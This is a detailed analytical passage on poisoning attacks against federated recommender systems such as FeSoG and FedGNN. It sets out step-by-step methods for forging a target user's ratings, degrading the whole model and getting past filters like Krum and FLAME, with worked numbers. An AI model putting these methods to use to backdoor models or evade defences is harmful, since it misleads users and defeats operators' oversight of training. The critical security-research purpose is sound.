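Liu and colleagues assume that clients "provide correct information and cannot tamper with the training process". They also assume that clients and the server follow the rules, though both may be curious about other people's data. False ratings already break the assumption that clients provide correct information. A rewritten app can also tamper with training, and it can exploit several features of FeSoG to do so.

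The most unusual thing FeSoG's server sends is the table of all users' embeddings, which goes to every client it selects and includes the ones the seller needed to calculate the update (−72, 48). *Graph Federated Learning for Personalized Privacy Recommendation* (2025), by contrast, describes a design in which clients send the server only item embeddings. The embeddings in FeSoG's table are not exactly the ones used for predictions, because Ada's phone first combines hers with those of her friends and items, but they are a much better starting point than random guesses.

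Clients can also help change other people's embeddings. Ada's predictions depend on her friends' embeddings, so her phone also computes and uploads gradients for them. The server doesn't have the friend lists, so it can't check whether a client that uploads a gradient for Ada's embedding belongs to one of her friends. *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* describes an attack that exploits clients' access to a target user's embedding and their freedom to choose pseudo-items and labels.

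Someone who can only enter ratings might also use the friend links. If Ada has named Cara as a friend, Cara's false rating changes Cara's embedding, which affects Ada's predictions. But the seller would need an account that Ada already trusts, whereas in FedGNN the seller would only need to rate an item that Ada has also rated. No experiment has compared the two routes.

Pseudo-item labels also depend on the client's honesty. An unmodified app rounds its predicted rating to get the label, so a prediction of 3.4 becomes a 3 and the error on a pseudo-item is never more than half a star. A modified app can label the supplement 5 when the prediction is 1, and the server receives only the resulting gradient.

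Honest phones might then reinforce the attack. Suppose the seller raises Ada's predicted rating for the supplement from 1 to 1.25. If her phone picks the supplement as a pseudo-item, it rounds the prediction to 1 and trains the model back towards that. But if the seller raises the prediction to 4.6, her phone rounds it to 5 and trains the model towards 5. Rounding should therefore undo small changes and strengthen large ones. This is again an inference, but pseudo-items are common enough for it to matter. Liu and colleagues suggest 100 per client for Ciao. At that setting, an average item would receive about seven pseudo-labels in one pass through all the users, compared with 1.6 real ratings in the training data.

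There is little evidence that these labels improve the model enough to offset the risk. Pseudo-items are useful for hiding which items a user rated. Liu and colleagues say that they also make training more robust, but removing them reduced the error on all three datasets, by 5.1% on Epinions and about 0.6% on the other two.

A rewritten app can most easily falsify its reported interaction count, *N*ₖ. On the Ciao dataset, a typical client with ten pseudo-items would report about 33 interactions. In a batch of 128 such clients, each contributes 0.8% of the average for the shared network weights. If one of them reported 3,300 instead, it would contribute 44%. FedGNN's published algorithm counts every client in a round equally, so inflating *N*ₖ would not work there unless the operator switched to the usual weighting by data size.

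No one seems to have tested false counts on FeSoG, but they have reduced the accuracy of an image classifier. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021), Shi, Wan and colleagues trained the classifier with 20 clients. Some trained normally on 100 images but lied about how much data they had, so they received the same weight as clients with 2,500. With eight such clients, accuracy fell by about 20% under two aggregation rules designed to resist attacks. Shi and colleagues chose this case because a client that claims far more data than everyone else would be easier to spot, as would the client reporting 3,300 interactions.

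Exaggerating the sample count by a smaller amount can still help an attacker. *UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attacked federated news recommenders with 1% of clients malicious. These clients sent altered gradients and reported a sample count three standard deviations above the average. In one dataset the average was about 3, so they reported 12, well below the highest honest count of 62. The attack was weaker when they reported their true counts. For the typical FeSoG client on Ciao, a fourfold exaggeration would raise its share of the gradient average from 0.8% to about 3%.

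## Forcing chosen ratings for a chosen user in FeSoG

FeSoG's server sends every client the embeddings of all users, and it can't check which pseudo-items a client picks or how the client labels them. Arazzi, Conti, Nocera and Picek exploited both weaknesses in *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning*, presented at the CCS security conference in 2023. In their Backdoor Mode attack, a group of malicious clients makes the model predict chosen ratings for one chosen user. The supplement seller could use it to make one older shopper's phone predict five stars for the supplement. The same paper's Adversarial Mode tries to make the model worse for everyone.

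This backdoor's trigger is the pairing of the target user with a target item, so the forged rating should appear whenever the target user's phone predicts a rating for that item.

### How a malicious client builds its update

The malicious clients first agree on the target user, the target items and the rating they want for each item. In every round, each of them then does the following:

1. It predicts ratings for the items its own user has really rated, and compares the predictions with the real ratings, as an honest client would.
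2. It takes the agreed target items in place of random pseudo-items. It predicts their ratings with the target user's embedding, which it finds in the table from the server.
3. It labels the target items with the agreed ratings, where an honest client would use its own rounded predictions.
4. It combines both sets of errors in one loss, computes the gradient, applies FeSoG's usual clipping and noise, and uploads the result.

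The loss in the last step is

*L* = √( [ Σ(*R*ᵢ − *u′* · *v*ᵢ)² + Σ(*F*ⱼ − *w* · *v*ⱼ)² ] / (*n* + *q*) )

The first sum covers the *n* items that the client's user has rated. *R*ᵢ is a real rating, *v*ᵢ is the item's embedding, and *u′* is the user's embedding after the phone has mixed in the embeddings of friends and rated items. The second sum covers the *q* target items, where *F*ⱼ is the forged rating and *w* is the target user's embedding.

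The published formula has no squares, although the paper calls the loss a root mean squared error. Without squares, positive and negative errors would cancel, and raising every prediction would keep lowering the loss regardless of the ratings the attacker chose. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, since Liu and colleagues include the squares in FeSoG's original loss.

A malicious client could skip the clipping, but the researchers keep it because a clipped update looks more like an honest one. The real ratings in the first sum similarly give the update some honest content, and they help keep the model accurate on everything the attacker isn't targeting.

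The attacker needs full control of the software on the malicious phones and must know which row of the table belongs to the target user. They don't need the target's ratings or friend list, any honest client's update, or knowledge of which filter the server uses. The paper doesn't explain how they would find the target's row. FeSoG's clients look up their friends' embeddings by user ID, so a phone whose owner has named Ada as a friend must already hold her ID. A stranger would need another way to match her to a row.

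The attacker also has to pick items that the target hasn't rated, because the target's own phone would otherwise train against the forged ratings. This is easy when there are many items to choose from. The average user in the Ciao data has rated 39 of 104,975 items, so almost any item the attacker picked would be unrated.

### A forged rating in numbers

Suppose the target user's embedding is (1, 2) and the target item's is (1, 0.5). The predicted rating is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the malicious clients are trying to raise it to 5. To simplify the arithmetic, we hold the user embeddings fixed, ignore the noise, and use the squared error on this one rating as the loss. The square root in the full loss would change the size of the item's gradient but not its direction.

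The gradient for the item's embedding is 2 × (2 − 5) × (1, 2) = (−6, −12). Every malicious client computes the same gradient because they all use the same user, item and rating. If only malicious clients train on the item in that round, the average over those clients is also (−6, −12). At a learning rate of 0.1, a single step moves the item to (1.6, 1.7), and the target user's predicted rating becomes 1.6 + 3.4 = 5, the chosen rating.

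Clipping makes the attack much slower. The gradient (−6, −12) has a length of 13.4, and FeSoG's limit is 0.3. A gradient of length 0.3 in the same direction moves the item by 0.03 and raises the prediction by 0.067, so the attack needs about 45 steps to reach 5. This calculation follows the CCS paper, which describes a limit on the gradient's length. Liu and colleagues describe a limit on its largest entry, and shrinking the gradient to meet that limit would give 40 steps. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.01, at which the clipped attack would need roughly 450 steps.

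A real server would also receive updates from honest clients that had rated the item. Clipping limits those updates too, so outnumbered honest clients can't compensate by sending larger ones. The outcome depends mainly on how many honest and malicious clients train on the item. Extra malicious clients help the attack outweigh honest ratings, but they don't speed it up in this example because they all send the same gradient.

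FeSoG's noise probably makes little difference, since it is small and tends to cancel out over many clients and rounds.

### Other people's predictions move too

All users share the item's embedding, so the attack also changes predictions for other users. For a second user with the embedding (2, −0.5), the item's predicted rating starts at 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and rises to 3.2 − 0.85 = 2.35 after the unclipped step. The clipped attack moves the item's embedding along the same line to the same point, so it would change this prediction by the same amount unless honest clients corrected the embedding on the way.

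The size of the drift depends on how similar the two users' embeddings are. The attack has added 0.6 × (1, 2) to the item's embedding, so each user's predicted rating changes by 0.6 times the dot product of their embedding with the target's. That product is 5 for the target, whose predicted rating rises by 3 points, and 1 for the second user, whose predicted rating rises by 0.6. A user with the same embedding as the target would also see the prediction rise to 5, and a user whose product with the target was negative would see it fall.

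Real embeddings are longer, which should reduce the drift. Liu and colleagues got their best results with embeddings of 16 or 32 numbers. If users' embeddings were random lists of 16 numbers, forcing a three-point rise for one user would typically change another's prediction by about 0.75, as often down as up. Trained embeddings are probably more alike than random ones, and those of users with similar tastes certainly should be, so a real model would spread more of the change to the target's nearest neighbours.

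*Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* describes the backdoor as controlling these ratings for the target user only. But the loss has no term that keeps other users' predictions unchanged, and the paper doesn't report other users' predicted ratings for the target items.

The malicious clients also work with the target's embedding from the server's table, but her phone predicts ratings with a slightly different one, which mixes in her friends and rated items. Suppose this mixing turns (1, 2) into (1.2, 1.5). The attack then raises the prediction on her phone from 1.95 to 4.47, which still misses the forged rating by half a star. The miss would be larger for a user whose phone mixed in more. The paper describes the predicted rating as the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings, but doesn't make clear which version of the user's embedding it used to measure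 success. If it used the table's version, the results somewhat overstate the attack's effect on the target's phone.

### Why this is more than a false rating

Suppose the seller has only the second user's log-in, and that user's embedding is (2, −0.5). The seller gives the item five stars and lets the app train as usual. The app had predicted 1.75, so the gradient is 2 × (1.75 − 5) × (2, −0.5) = (−13, 3.25), and one unclipped step moves the item to (2.3, 0.175). The second user's predicted rating rises to 4.51, but the target user's rises only from 2 to 2.65.

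A seller with log-ins would need accounts with tastes similar to the target user's to aim the attack more accurately. In Backdoor Mode, every malicious phone pushes the item directly towards the target user, regardless of the phone owner's tastes.

A false rating stays in an account's history, where the platform or the account's real owner might notice it. In Backdoor Mode, no account ever rates the target item, and the histories on the malicious phones can be entirely genuine. The forged rating exists only inside the altered loss, so the paper's other name for the attack, "deceptive rating injection", is a little misleading. Backdoor Mode is model poisoning, and its success rates can't be used to estimate what an attacker who has only log-ins could achieve.

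### Four filters

The researchers tested the attack on FeSoG with each of four filters that a server might apply to incoming updates. All four come from general research on distributed or federated learning, and none was designed for recommenders.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours among the other updates, then keeps only the update with the smallest total. The number of neighbours is the number of clients, minus the assumed number of attackers, minus two.

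Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the trimmed mean. For each number in the updates, this method drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9, the ordinary average is 1.96, but dropping the highest and lowest values gives 0.23.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defense that checks for signs of collusion. It adds up each client's updates over time and reduces the weight of clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, but it works poorly against a single attacker because there are no colluding clients with similar updates.

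*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) groups the updates by direction and keeps one group containing more than half of the clients. It then shrinks any update longer than the median to the median length and adds random noise to the combined model. It gives every client equal weight, regardless of how much data the client reports.

Three of these filters depend on an honest majority. FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the trimmed mean can drop fewer than half of the values from each end, and Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 clients when f of them are attackers. The CCS paper gives the limit on attackers for Krum and the trimmed mean as half of the clients plus one, which is more than either method can handle.

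### What the experiments found

The researchers used the same three datasets as Liu and colleagues. Filmtrust has 874 users and 1,957 films, Ciao has 7,317 users, and Epinions has 18,069 users and 261,246 items. For each dataset, they randomly picked one target user and ten items that this user hadn't rated.

They measured success with the Favourable Case Rate (FCR), the share of target items whose predicted rating is within the model's usual error of the forged rating. The table gives the FCR, followed by the model's root mean squared error on ordinary test ratings.

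| | Filmtrust | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 20%; 2.06 | 20%; 2.16 | 30%; 1.79 |
| Attack, Krum | 80%; 2.03 | 100%; 2.15 | 100%; 1.79 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 80%; 2.05 | 100%; 2.19 | 100%; 1.79 |
| Attack, FoolsGold | 80%; 2.07 | 100%; 2.19 | 100%; 1.78 |
| Attack, FLAME | 80%; 2.05 | 100%; 2.18 | 100%; 1.79 |

None of the filters stopped the attack. The FoolsGold result is the most surprising, since FoolsGold is designed to find clients with a shared aim and all the malicious clients were working towards the same ten ratings. The table has no row for the attack without a filter, so it doesn't show whether the filters weakened the attack. On Filmtrust, for example, the attack failed on two items, but it might have failed on them without a filter too.

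According to the paper's summary, the backdoor was fully effective in 93% of cases. This is the average of 80%, 100% and 100%, or 28 of 30 items.

The paper doesn't report what share of the clients the attacker controlled in these tests. Its general set-up lists shares from 10% to 50%, with 30% as the starting point for Adversarial Mode. If Backdoor Mode also used 30%, the attacker controlled 262 phones on Filmtrust, about 2,200 on Ciao and about 5,400 on Epinions, all to change ten predictions for one person. At 10%, the numbers would be 87, about 730 and about 1,800. At 50%, Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME would all have been outside the conditions they were designed for, so their failure would be expected. The paper assumes that the attacker controls "only a limited set of clients", but even 10% is a lot of phones to take over to target one person.

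The model's overall error hardly changed, and the researchers take this as a sign that the attack leaves other predictions intact. This suggests that the attack left most of the model unharmed, but it is a very weak test of whether other users' predictions for the target items changed. The test set holds a fifth of the ratings, about 57,000 on Ciao, and ten average items would account for about five of those. The attack could have ruined every user's predictions for these ten items without visibly changing the overall error.

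### A prediction of 3 can count as a forced 5

The FCR is easy to satisfy when the recommender is inaccurate, because its margin is the standard error of the estimate, which for this many ratings nearly equals the root mean squared error. On Ciao that is about 2.2 stars on a five-point scale. If the malicious clients forge a 5, any prediction above about 2.8 is close enough to count. A phone that predicted 3 stars for the supplement would probably not recommend it, but the attack would still count as a complete success under the FCR.

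The margin is a little tighter on the other datasets. A forged 5 on Epinions requires a prediction above about 3.2, and a forged 8 on Filmtrust, the maximum rating there, requires one above about 5.9. If FeSoG had been as accurate on Ciao as the best centralized system Liu and colleagues tested, the prediction would have had to exceed 4.

The published algorithm for the FCR also leaves out the absolute value of the error. If it subtracts the prediction from the forged rating, it would count a prediction of 50 as a success when the forged rating is 5, because the error of −45 is below the margin. FeSoG's predictions are dot products that are not limited to the rating scale, so they can overshoot it.

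Even so, the attack clearly changed the predictions. Without it, only two of the ten Ciao items and three of the ten Epinions items met the same loose standard. The FCR shows that the predictions moved much closer to the forged ratings, but it can't show that they matched them.

### Moving the worst items to the top

The researchers' final experiment is better evidence. They trained FeSoG without an attack, ranked all the items by their predicted ratings for a target user, and took the bottom ten. They then attacked the model to raise these items' predicted ratings, and counted how many ended above a recommendation threshold, which they varied from 50% to 90% of the highest possible rating. To test lowering ratings, they attacked the top ten items and counted how many fell below thresholds from 50% down to 10%.

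On Ciao and Epinions, the attack succeeded at every threshold in both directions. The ten items that the model had ranked lowest for the user all ended with predicted ratings above 4.5 out of 5. A rating of 2.8 could satisfy the FCR, so chance or a generous margin are unlikely to explain this result.

On Filmtrust, the attack also worked at most thresholds, but its success rate fell to 30% at the strictest one in each direction. For pushing, that threshold was 7.2 out of 8. All ten items had passed the previous threshold, 6.4, so seven must have ended between 6.4 and 7.2. These are still high ratings for films the model had placed at the bottom of the list.

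The attack may have buried items more successfully than the results suggest. Filmtrust's ratings start at 1, but the strictest threshold was 10% of 8, or 0.8, so an attacker who forged the lowest possible rating and achieved it exactly would still have failed this test. All ten items fell below 1.6 and three fell below 0.8. The other seven ended between those two values, as a successfully forced 1 would.

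The same threshold on Ciao and Epinions is 0.5, which is also below any real rating, since Liu and colleagues give the scale as 1 to 5. But the CCS paper gives the scale as 0 to 5 for those two datasets and 1 to 8 for Filmtrust. The malicious clients may have forged a 0 on Ciao and Epinions and a 1 on Filmtrust, which would explain why Filmtrust was the only dataset where ratings seemed hard to push below the lowest threshold. This is an inference from the numbers, because the paper doesn't list the forged ratings.

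The researchers ran this experiment on a recommender they built on top of their FeSoG model, though the paper calls it a test on a real recommender system. It recommended any item whose predicted rating passed the threshold. A shop usually has room for only a few items, so the target item would have to outrank the others. With a model as inaccurate as FeSoG on Ciao, many other items might also have had predictions above 4.5. The researchers didn't measure whether the target items reached the user's top ten. The paper also doesn't report whether any of the four filters was running, or how many clients were malicious.

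### Why Filmtrust was harder

The researchers suggest that Filmtrust resisted the attack because it has so few items. With fewer items, several honest clients are more likely to sample the same target item, and their updates could partly overwrite the attacker's.

The numbers fit the first half of this explanation. If each client picks ten pseudo-items at random, an average Filmtrust item is picked about 4.5 times in one pass through all the users, compared with about 0.7 times for an average item on Ciao or Epinions. Each Filmtrust item also has more real ratings to offset the false ones.

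The second half is less certain. Honest phones label pseudo-items with their own rounded predictions, so they can reinforce a large change as well as undo a small one. Real ratings don't have this problem, so they are more likely than pseudo-items to have done the overwriting. Attackers also greatly outnumbered the honest clients training on each target item. Even if attackers controlled only 10% of the Filmtrust clients, 87 of their phones would train on each target item, against about nine honest contributions per pass, counting both real ratings and pseudo-items.

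Short training may also explain why some items fell short of 7.2. The paper's graphs of Filmtrust training cover a little over 600 steps, compared with more than 5,000 for Ciao and 8,000 for Epinions. Clipping limits how far an item can move in each step, so the attack could move items much less on Filmtrust, where predictions also had further to rise because the scale reaches 8. In the worked example, 600 clipped steps at a learning rate of 0.01 could raise a prediction by about 4 points, which isn't enough to cover an eight-point scale. Predictions would rise faster for a target user with a longer embedding, so the example can't show that the attack had too few steps.

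These explanations could be tested separately. Giving every honest client more pseudo-items should weaken the attack on Filmtrust if the researchers' explanation is right, and training for longer should strengthen it if training time was the problem. The paper varied the number of pseudo-items from 10 to 100 but shows the results only for Adversarial Mode.

### One user per dataset

These percentages are rough because they come from one target user and ten items per dataset. Even if the ten items were independent trials, 8 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, and 10 out of 10 with a rate as low as 69%. But the items aren't independent, because the attack on all ten uses the same person's embedding. If that embedding is easy to exploit, the attack is more likely to succeed on every item. The four filters don't add much to the sample either, since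 the paper describes only one randomly chosen user for each dataset.

In the first Filmtrust experiment, two of the ten random films failed even the FCR's loose standard, which for a forged rating of 8 means a prediction above 5.9. In the second, all ten of the worst-ranked films ended with predictions above 6.4, although they should have been harder to push up. The difference might come from the filters, the forged ratings or the choice of user, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

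Moving ten items from the bottom of the ranking to above 4.5 on two separate datasets is a large effect, so the sample is large enough to show that the attack can work, but it is too small to show which users are most at risk. A user with few ratings and no friends on the service has a table embedding that hardly any honest clients train, so the attacker can rely on it changing little between rounds. The embedding of a user with many friends changes more often, because each friend's phone also uploads gradients for it. The attack might work less well on that user, but testing this would require attacking many users with different numbers of friends and ratings.

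## Spoiling the whole model, and why outlier filters missed it

Backdoor Mode changes only ten predictions, so it is not very surprising that a filter could miss it. Adversarial Mode, the other attack in *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning*, worsens predictions for everybody, yet the same four filters missed it too. The paper's explanation is that honest clients pick up the damaged items as pseudo-items and spread the damage. A later study of a different attack points to a simpler cause: most items have so few honest raters that a handful of malicious clients can outnumber them. The difference matters because an operator can switch off pseudo-items but can't make people rate obscure items.

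### Pseudo-items designed to be wrong

An honest FeSoG client picks real items at random as its pseudo-items. In Adversarial Mode, a malicious client makes up its own in every round:

1. It fills the embeddings of its pseudo-items with random noise.
2. It freezes the rest of the model and adjusts only these fake embeddings, to make its own loss as large as possible.
3. It trains as an honest client would, but with the fake embeddings in place of the real ones.
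4. It applies the usual clipping and noise, and uploads the result.

The labels for the fake items come from the model's predictions after the previous round. The client presumably keeps these labels fixed while it adjusts the embeddings. If it instead rounded each new prediction to get a new label, the error could never exceed half a star.

Suppose the user's embedding is (1, 2) and a real item's is (1, 0.5). The predicted rating is then 2, and the label is also 2, so an honest client would find no error and would not change the item. The malicious client replaces the item's embedding with (4, 4), which gives a prediction of 12 and an error of 10. Its gradient for the item then points along (1, 2). If the client uploads this gradient under the real item's ID, the server moves the real item's embedding in the opposite direction, and its predicted rating falls below 2. The error from the fake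 embedding also enters the gradients for the user's embedding, the friends' embeddings and the shared network weights.

FeSoG's loss makes such an update hard to recognise by its size. The attack paper's formula for the loss omits the squares. With them restored, it is *L* = √(Σ*e*² / *N*), where *e* is the error on one item and *N* is the total number of rated items and pseudo-items. The gradient for an item's embedding is *e* / (*N* × *L*) times the user's embedding. A larger error also increases *L*, so the gradient can't grow indefinitely.

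A typical Ciao client has 23 training ratings. If the model mispredicts each by 2 stars and the client adds ten pseudo-items, the multiplier for each rated item is about 0.036 when the client is honest. If the client is malicious and has an error of 10 stars on every fake item, the multiplier is 0.053 for each fake item and falls to 0.011 for each rated item. No error could raise the multiplier for the fake items above 0.055. The attack therefore shifts the update from real ratings to fake items without making it much larger. Gradients for the user's embedding and the network can still become large, because they also depend on the fake embeddings, but the client clips them.

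### What Adversarial Mode did to FeSoG

The main tests used 30% malicious clients and ten pseudo-items per client. The table gives the root mean squared error.

| | Filmtrust | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pseudo-items, no attack | 2.19 | 2.54 | 2.17 |
| Without pseudo-items, earlier attack | 2.37 | 2.80 | 2.36 |
| Full FeSoG, no attack | 2.08 | 2.18 | 1.79 |
| Full FeSoG, random fake embeddings | 2.06 | 2.20 | 1.78 |
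| Adversarial Mode, Krum | 3.03 | 3.02 | 2.71 |
| Adversarial Mode, trimmed mean | 3.23 | 3.00 | 2.66 |
| Adversarial Mode, FoolsGold | 3.21 | 3.07 | 2.79 |
| Adversarial Mode, FLAME | 3.01 | 3.05 | 2.69 |

Across the four filters, the error rose by an average of 39% on Ciao, 50% on Filmtrust and 51% on Epinions. The mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, rose by between 57% and 76%, depending on the dataset. The paper's summary gives the average damage as 60%, but the six increases, from two error measures on three datasets, average about 56%.

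This is serious damage to a model that was already worse on Ciao than guessing 3 for every item. An operator tracking the error during training would also see that something was wrong, but not which clients were responsible.

The earlier attack in the table, A Little Is Enough, keeps its malicious updates within the ordinary variation between clients. It raised the error by at most 10.2%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that pseudo-items give an attacker more power, but they ran the earlier attack only on the system without pseudo-items. Running it on full FeSoG would have shown whether pseudo-items make any attack stronger or Adversarial Mode is a better attack.

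The system without pseudo-items may also differ from FeSoG in some other way. Its error on Ciao was 2.54, higher than the full system's 2.18, whereas Liu and colleagues found that removing pseudo-items slightly reduced the error. The table has no result for Adversarial Mode without a filter, so the filters may have prevented some of the damage.

Random fake embeddings had no effect, and the researchers conclude that only an optimised attack can exploit pseudo-items. Rounding probably explains much of the lack of effect, since a client that predicts a rating from a random embedding and rounds the result has an error of at most half a star. Noise from different clients would also tend to cancel out.

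The researchers then varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 50%. The error rose only gradually with the number of attackers, and in places it hardly changed, so 10% of clients were enough to do much of the damage. They didn't test shares below 10%.

### Do honest clients spread the damage?

The researchers argue that after the first round, honest clients near the malicious ones start to sample the damaged items, and their updates spread the damage to a growing neighbourhood. As evidence, they show that the errors with and without the attack are almost identical early in training and that the gap widens later. But both models start from random embeddings, so their errors would be similar at first under any attack. Clipping also limits how far malicious clients can move the model in each round, so the gap could grow gradually even if honest clients did not spread the damage.

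The idea of a growing neighbourhood doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' original FeSoG design very well either. Each client samples pseudo-items from all the items its user hasn't rated, so a malicious client's friends are no more likely than strangers to pick a damaged item.

An honest client that does pick one can add only a little to the damage, because it trains towards its own rounded prediction. It can raise an inflated rating by at most half a star and then hold it there, which can make a large error last but doesn't reproduce the attacker's ten-star errors.

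The researchers also varied the number of pseudo-items per client from 10 to 100 and found little change in the damage. They conclude that a small number is enough to spread the attack. But the damage would also change little if sampling by honest clients contributed very little to it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, particularly if each malicious client also had ten times as many fake items.

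### Robustness, one item at a time

*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* explains why filters fail without pseudo-items. "Byzantine" clients may send any update at all. The paper's attack, Spattack, is unrelated to the attack of the same name by Yan and colleagues.

Most filters come from research on models in which every client trains every parameter. Suppose a server takes the median of each number in the clients' updates. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median stays within the range of the honest values, so its breakdown point is one half. But in a recommender with 1,000 clients, perhaps three have rated the supplement. The other 997 send zero for its embedding, so the median is zero and the embedding never changes.

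The researchers therefore apply the filter to each item separately and include only the clients that sent an update for it. The model can now learn, but the protection also depends on the item. If an item has *d* honest raters and *m* malicious clients send updates for it, a filter with breakdown point *α* can fail when

*m* / (*d* + *m*) > *α*, or equivalently *d* < *m*(1 − *α*) / *α*

For the median, *α* is one half, so the filter can fail as soon as *m* exceeds *d*, regardless of the share of all clients that are malicious. Even in a service with a million users, three malicious clients can defeat the filter when there are only two honest raters.

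The researchers extend this to a whole catalogue by assuming that the number of items with *x* raters follows a power law, falling in proportion to *x*^(−*β*). The share of items that *m* attackers can break is then at least 1 − *C*/(*β* − 1) × (*m*(1 − *α*)/*α*)^(1 − *β*), where *C* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They give the example of Steam, a dataset of 3,753 video-game players, where an attacker with 5% of the clients has 197 of them and 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions.

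The datasets used for FeSoG are much sparser than Steam, which has about 22 interactions per item:

| | Filmtrust | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 18,662 | 283,320 | 762,938 |
| Items | 1,957 | 104,975 | 261,246 |
| Ratings per item | 9.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Clients needed to outnumber an average item's raters | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| The same number as a share of users | 1.1% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

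Even these averages overstate how well protected a typical item is. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) found that the most popular 15% or so of items received more than half of all interactions, on both MovieLens and Amazon digital music. Most items therefore have fewer raters than the average. Popular items' embeddings also kept changing for longer in training, while those of unpopular items soon settled and received only small updates from honest clients, so those updates would do little to counter an attacker promoting an unpopular item.

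An attacker can exploit this weakness with the unmodified app. If a seller uses three accounts to give an obscure supplement five stars, those accounts may well be the majority of its raters, and a median would treat their gradients as normal. The app would still compute each gradient correctly, so the seller couldn't choose its direction as freely as someone with a rewritten app could.

### Four versions of Spattack

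Spattack is a model poisoning attack whose versions differ in what the attacker knows and how many items each malicious client attacks. In the two "omniscient" versions, the attacker sees every honest gradient in the current round. For each item, the malicious clients send gradients that add up to the negative of the honest total, so a plain average is zero and the model stops learning about that item. This is a worst case, since normally only the server sees the honest gradients.

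In the two "limited" versions, the attacker sees no honest gradients. The malicious clients all send the same random noise as their gradients, so it doesn't cancel out. Random fake embeddings had no effect on FeSoG, but in that case the clients still computed their gradients from rounded labels.

Each type of attacker either poisons every item or keeps its number of interactions below that of the most active honest client. The second option is harder to detect, because an average Steam player has about 31 interactions and a client that sent updates for all 5,134 games would be easy to find.

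The researchers first tested Spattack on federated matrix factorisation, without a graph or a filter. For each user, they mixed one item the user had chosen with 100 random ones and checked whether the model ranked the chosen item in the top ten. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. The table shows the success rates when 3% of clients were malicious.

| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
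|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40.5% | 46.3% | 69.3% |
| FedAttack | 40.9% | 46.3% | 64.3% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 29.2% | 39.8% | 6.2% |
| Limited, some items | 21.6% | 21.4% | 8.3% |
| Limited, all items | 16.0% | 19.4% | 3.2% |
| Omniscient, some items | 10.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| Omniscient, all items | 9.4% | 16.8% | 12.9% |

On MovieLens-100K, the omniscient attacks left the model no better than guessing. On Steam, random noise did more harm than cancelling the honest gradients, because it pushed the rankings well below chance. An older method that pushes against the average honest gradient beat three of Spattack's four versions on Steam, although the researchers write that Spattack clearly outperforms earlier attacks.

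FedAttack, which changes only the training examples, had no effect on the film data and did only moderate damage on Steam. Swapping likes and dislikes gave almost the same results. In this comparison, attackers who didn't alter the gradient calculation were far weaker than those who did.

### When the median fails

The tests with a median filter are the best evidence for the item-by-item explanation. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* gives these top-ten success rates for the omniscient attack on all items, with the number of malicious clients in brackets:

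| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of users who rated an item | 6.3% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Median, no attack | 38.5% | about 47% | about 50% |
| 1% malicious | 35.1% (9) | 44.2% (61) | 23.2% (37) |
| 3% malicious | 27.3% (29) | 8.4% (186) | 7.9% (116) |
| 5% malicious | 7.3% (49) | 9.2% (317) | 5.7% (197) |

The median fails at a lower share of malicious clients on datasets where items have fewer raters. With 1% malicious clients, the hit rate on Steam is less than half its normal level. The hit rate collapses between 1% and 3% on MovieLens-1M, and between 3% and 5% on MovieLens-100K. If only the overall share of attackers mattered, the median should hold up about equally well on all three datasets, and well beyond 5%. The limited attacker needed more clients on MovieLens-100K, where the average film has 59 ratings. With 49 of them sending noise for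 every item, the success rate was still 36.4%, but with 105 it was 2.3%.

The median does work below these thresholds. Without a filter, a single omniscient client on MovieLens-100K cut the success rate from 40.5% to 10.0% by sending the opposite of everyone else's total for every film. With the median, the same client reduced it only from 38.5% to 38.2%.

The median harms recommendations even when nobody attacks. On Steam, it lowered the normal success rate from 69% to about 50%. *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (2022) found that Krum and the trimmed mean also severely damaged a recommender without any attack. As in the tests on FedAttack, honest updates vary so much that a filter discards useful ones along with suspicious ones.

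That paper's own attack, ClusterAttack, tries to collapse the item embeddings into a few tight groups so the model can't tell the items apart. The researchers say filters missed it because the malicious clients kept their gradients no larger than normal ones, and because the differences between honest clients hid anything else unusual about them. Both reasons could apply to Adversarial Mode too. Clipping and the square root in the loss limit the size of its updates, and any two FeSoG clients usually train on almost entirely different items.

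### The test on FedGNN

The researchers also ran Spattack on a two-layer version of FedGNN, with 10% malicious clients (105 on MovieLens-100K and 417 on Steam). In one experiment, the attackers poisoned the GNN's weights and the item embeddings, and in another they poisoned only the item embeddings.

Recommendations became much worse in both experiments. The second is more informative because every client trains the GNN's weights, and an attacker with 10% of the clients can't outnumber the honest ones there. Damaging the item embeddings was still enough to spoil the recommendations. The attack also worked when clients applied FedGNN's differential privacy to their gradients.

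The median often did worse than a plain average. For most items, malicious updates were the majority, so the median could be a malicious update, while the average still included some of the honest signal. The paper plots the FedGNN results as bar charts without exact figures and tested only the 10% share. It shows that a graph-based recommender has the same weakness, but not how few clients an attacker would need.

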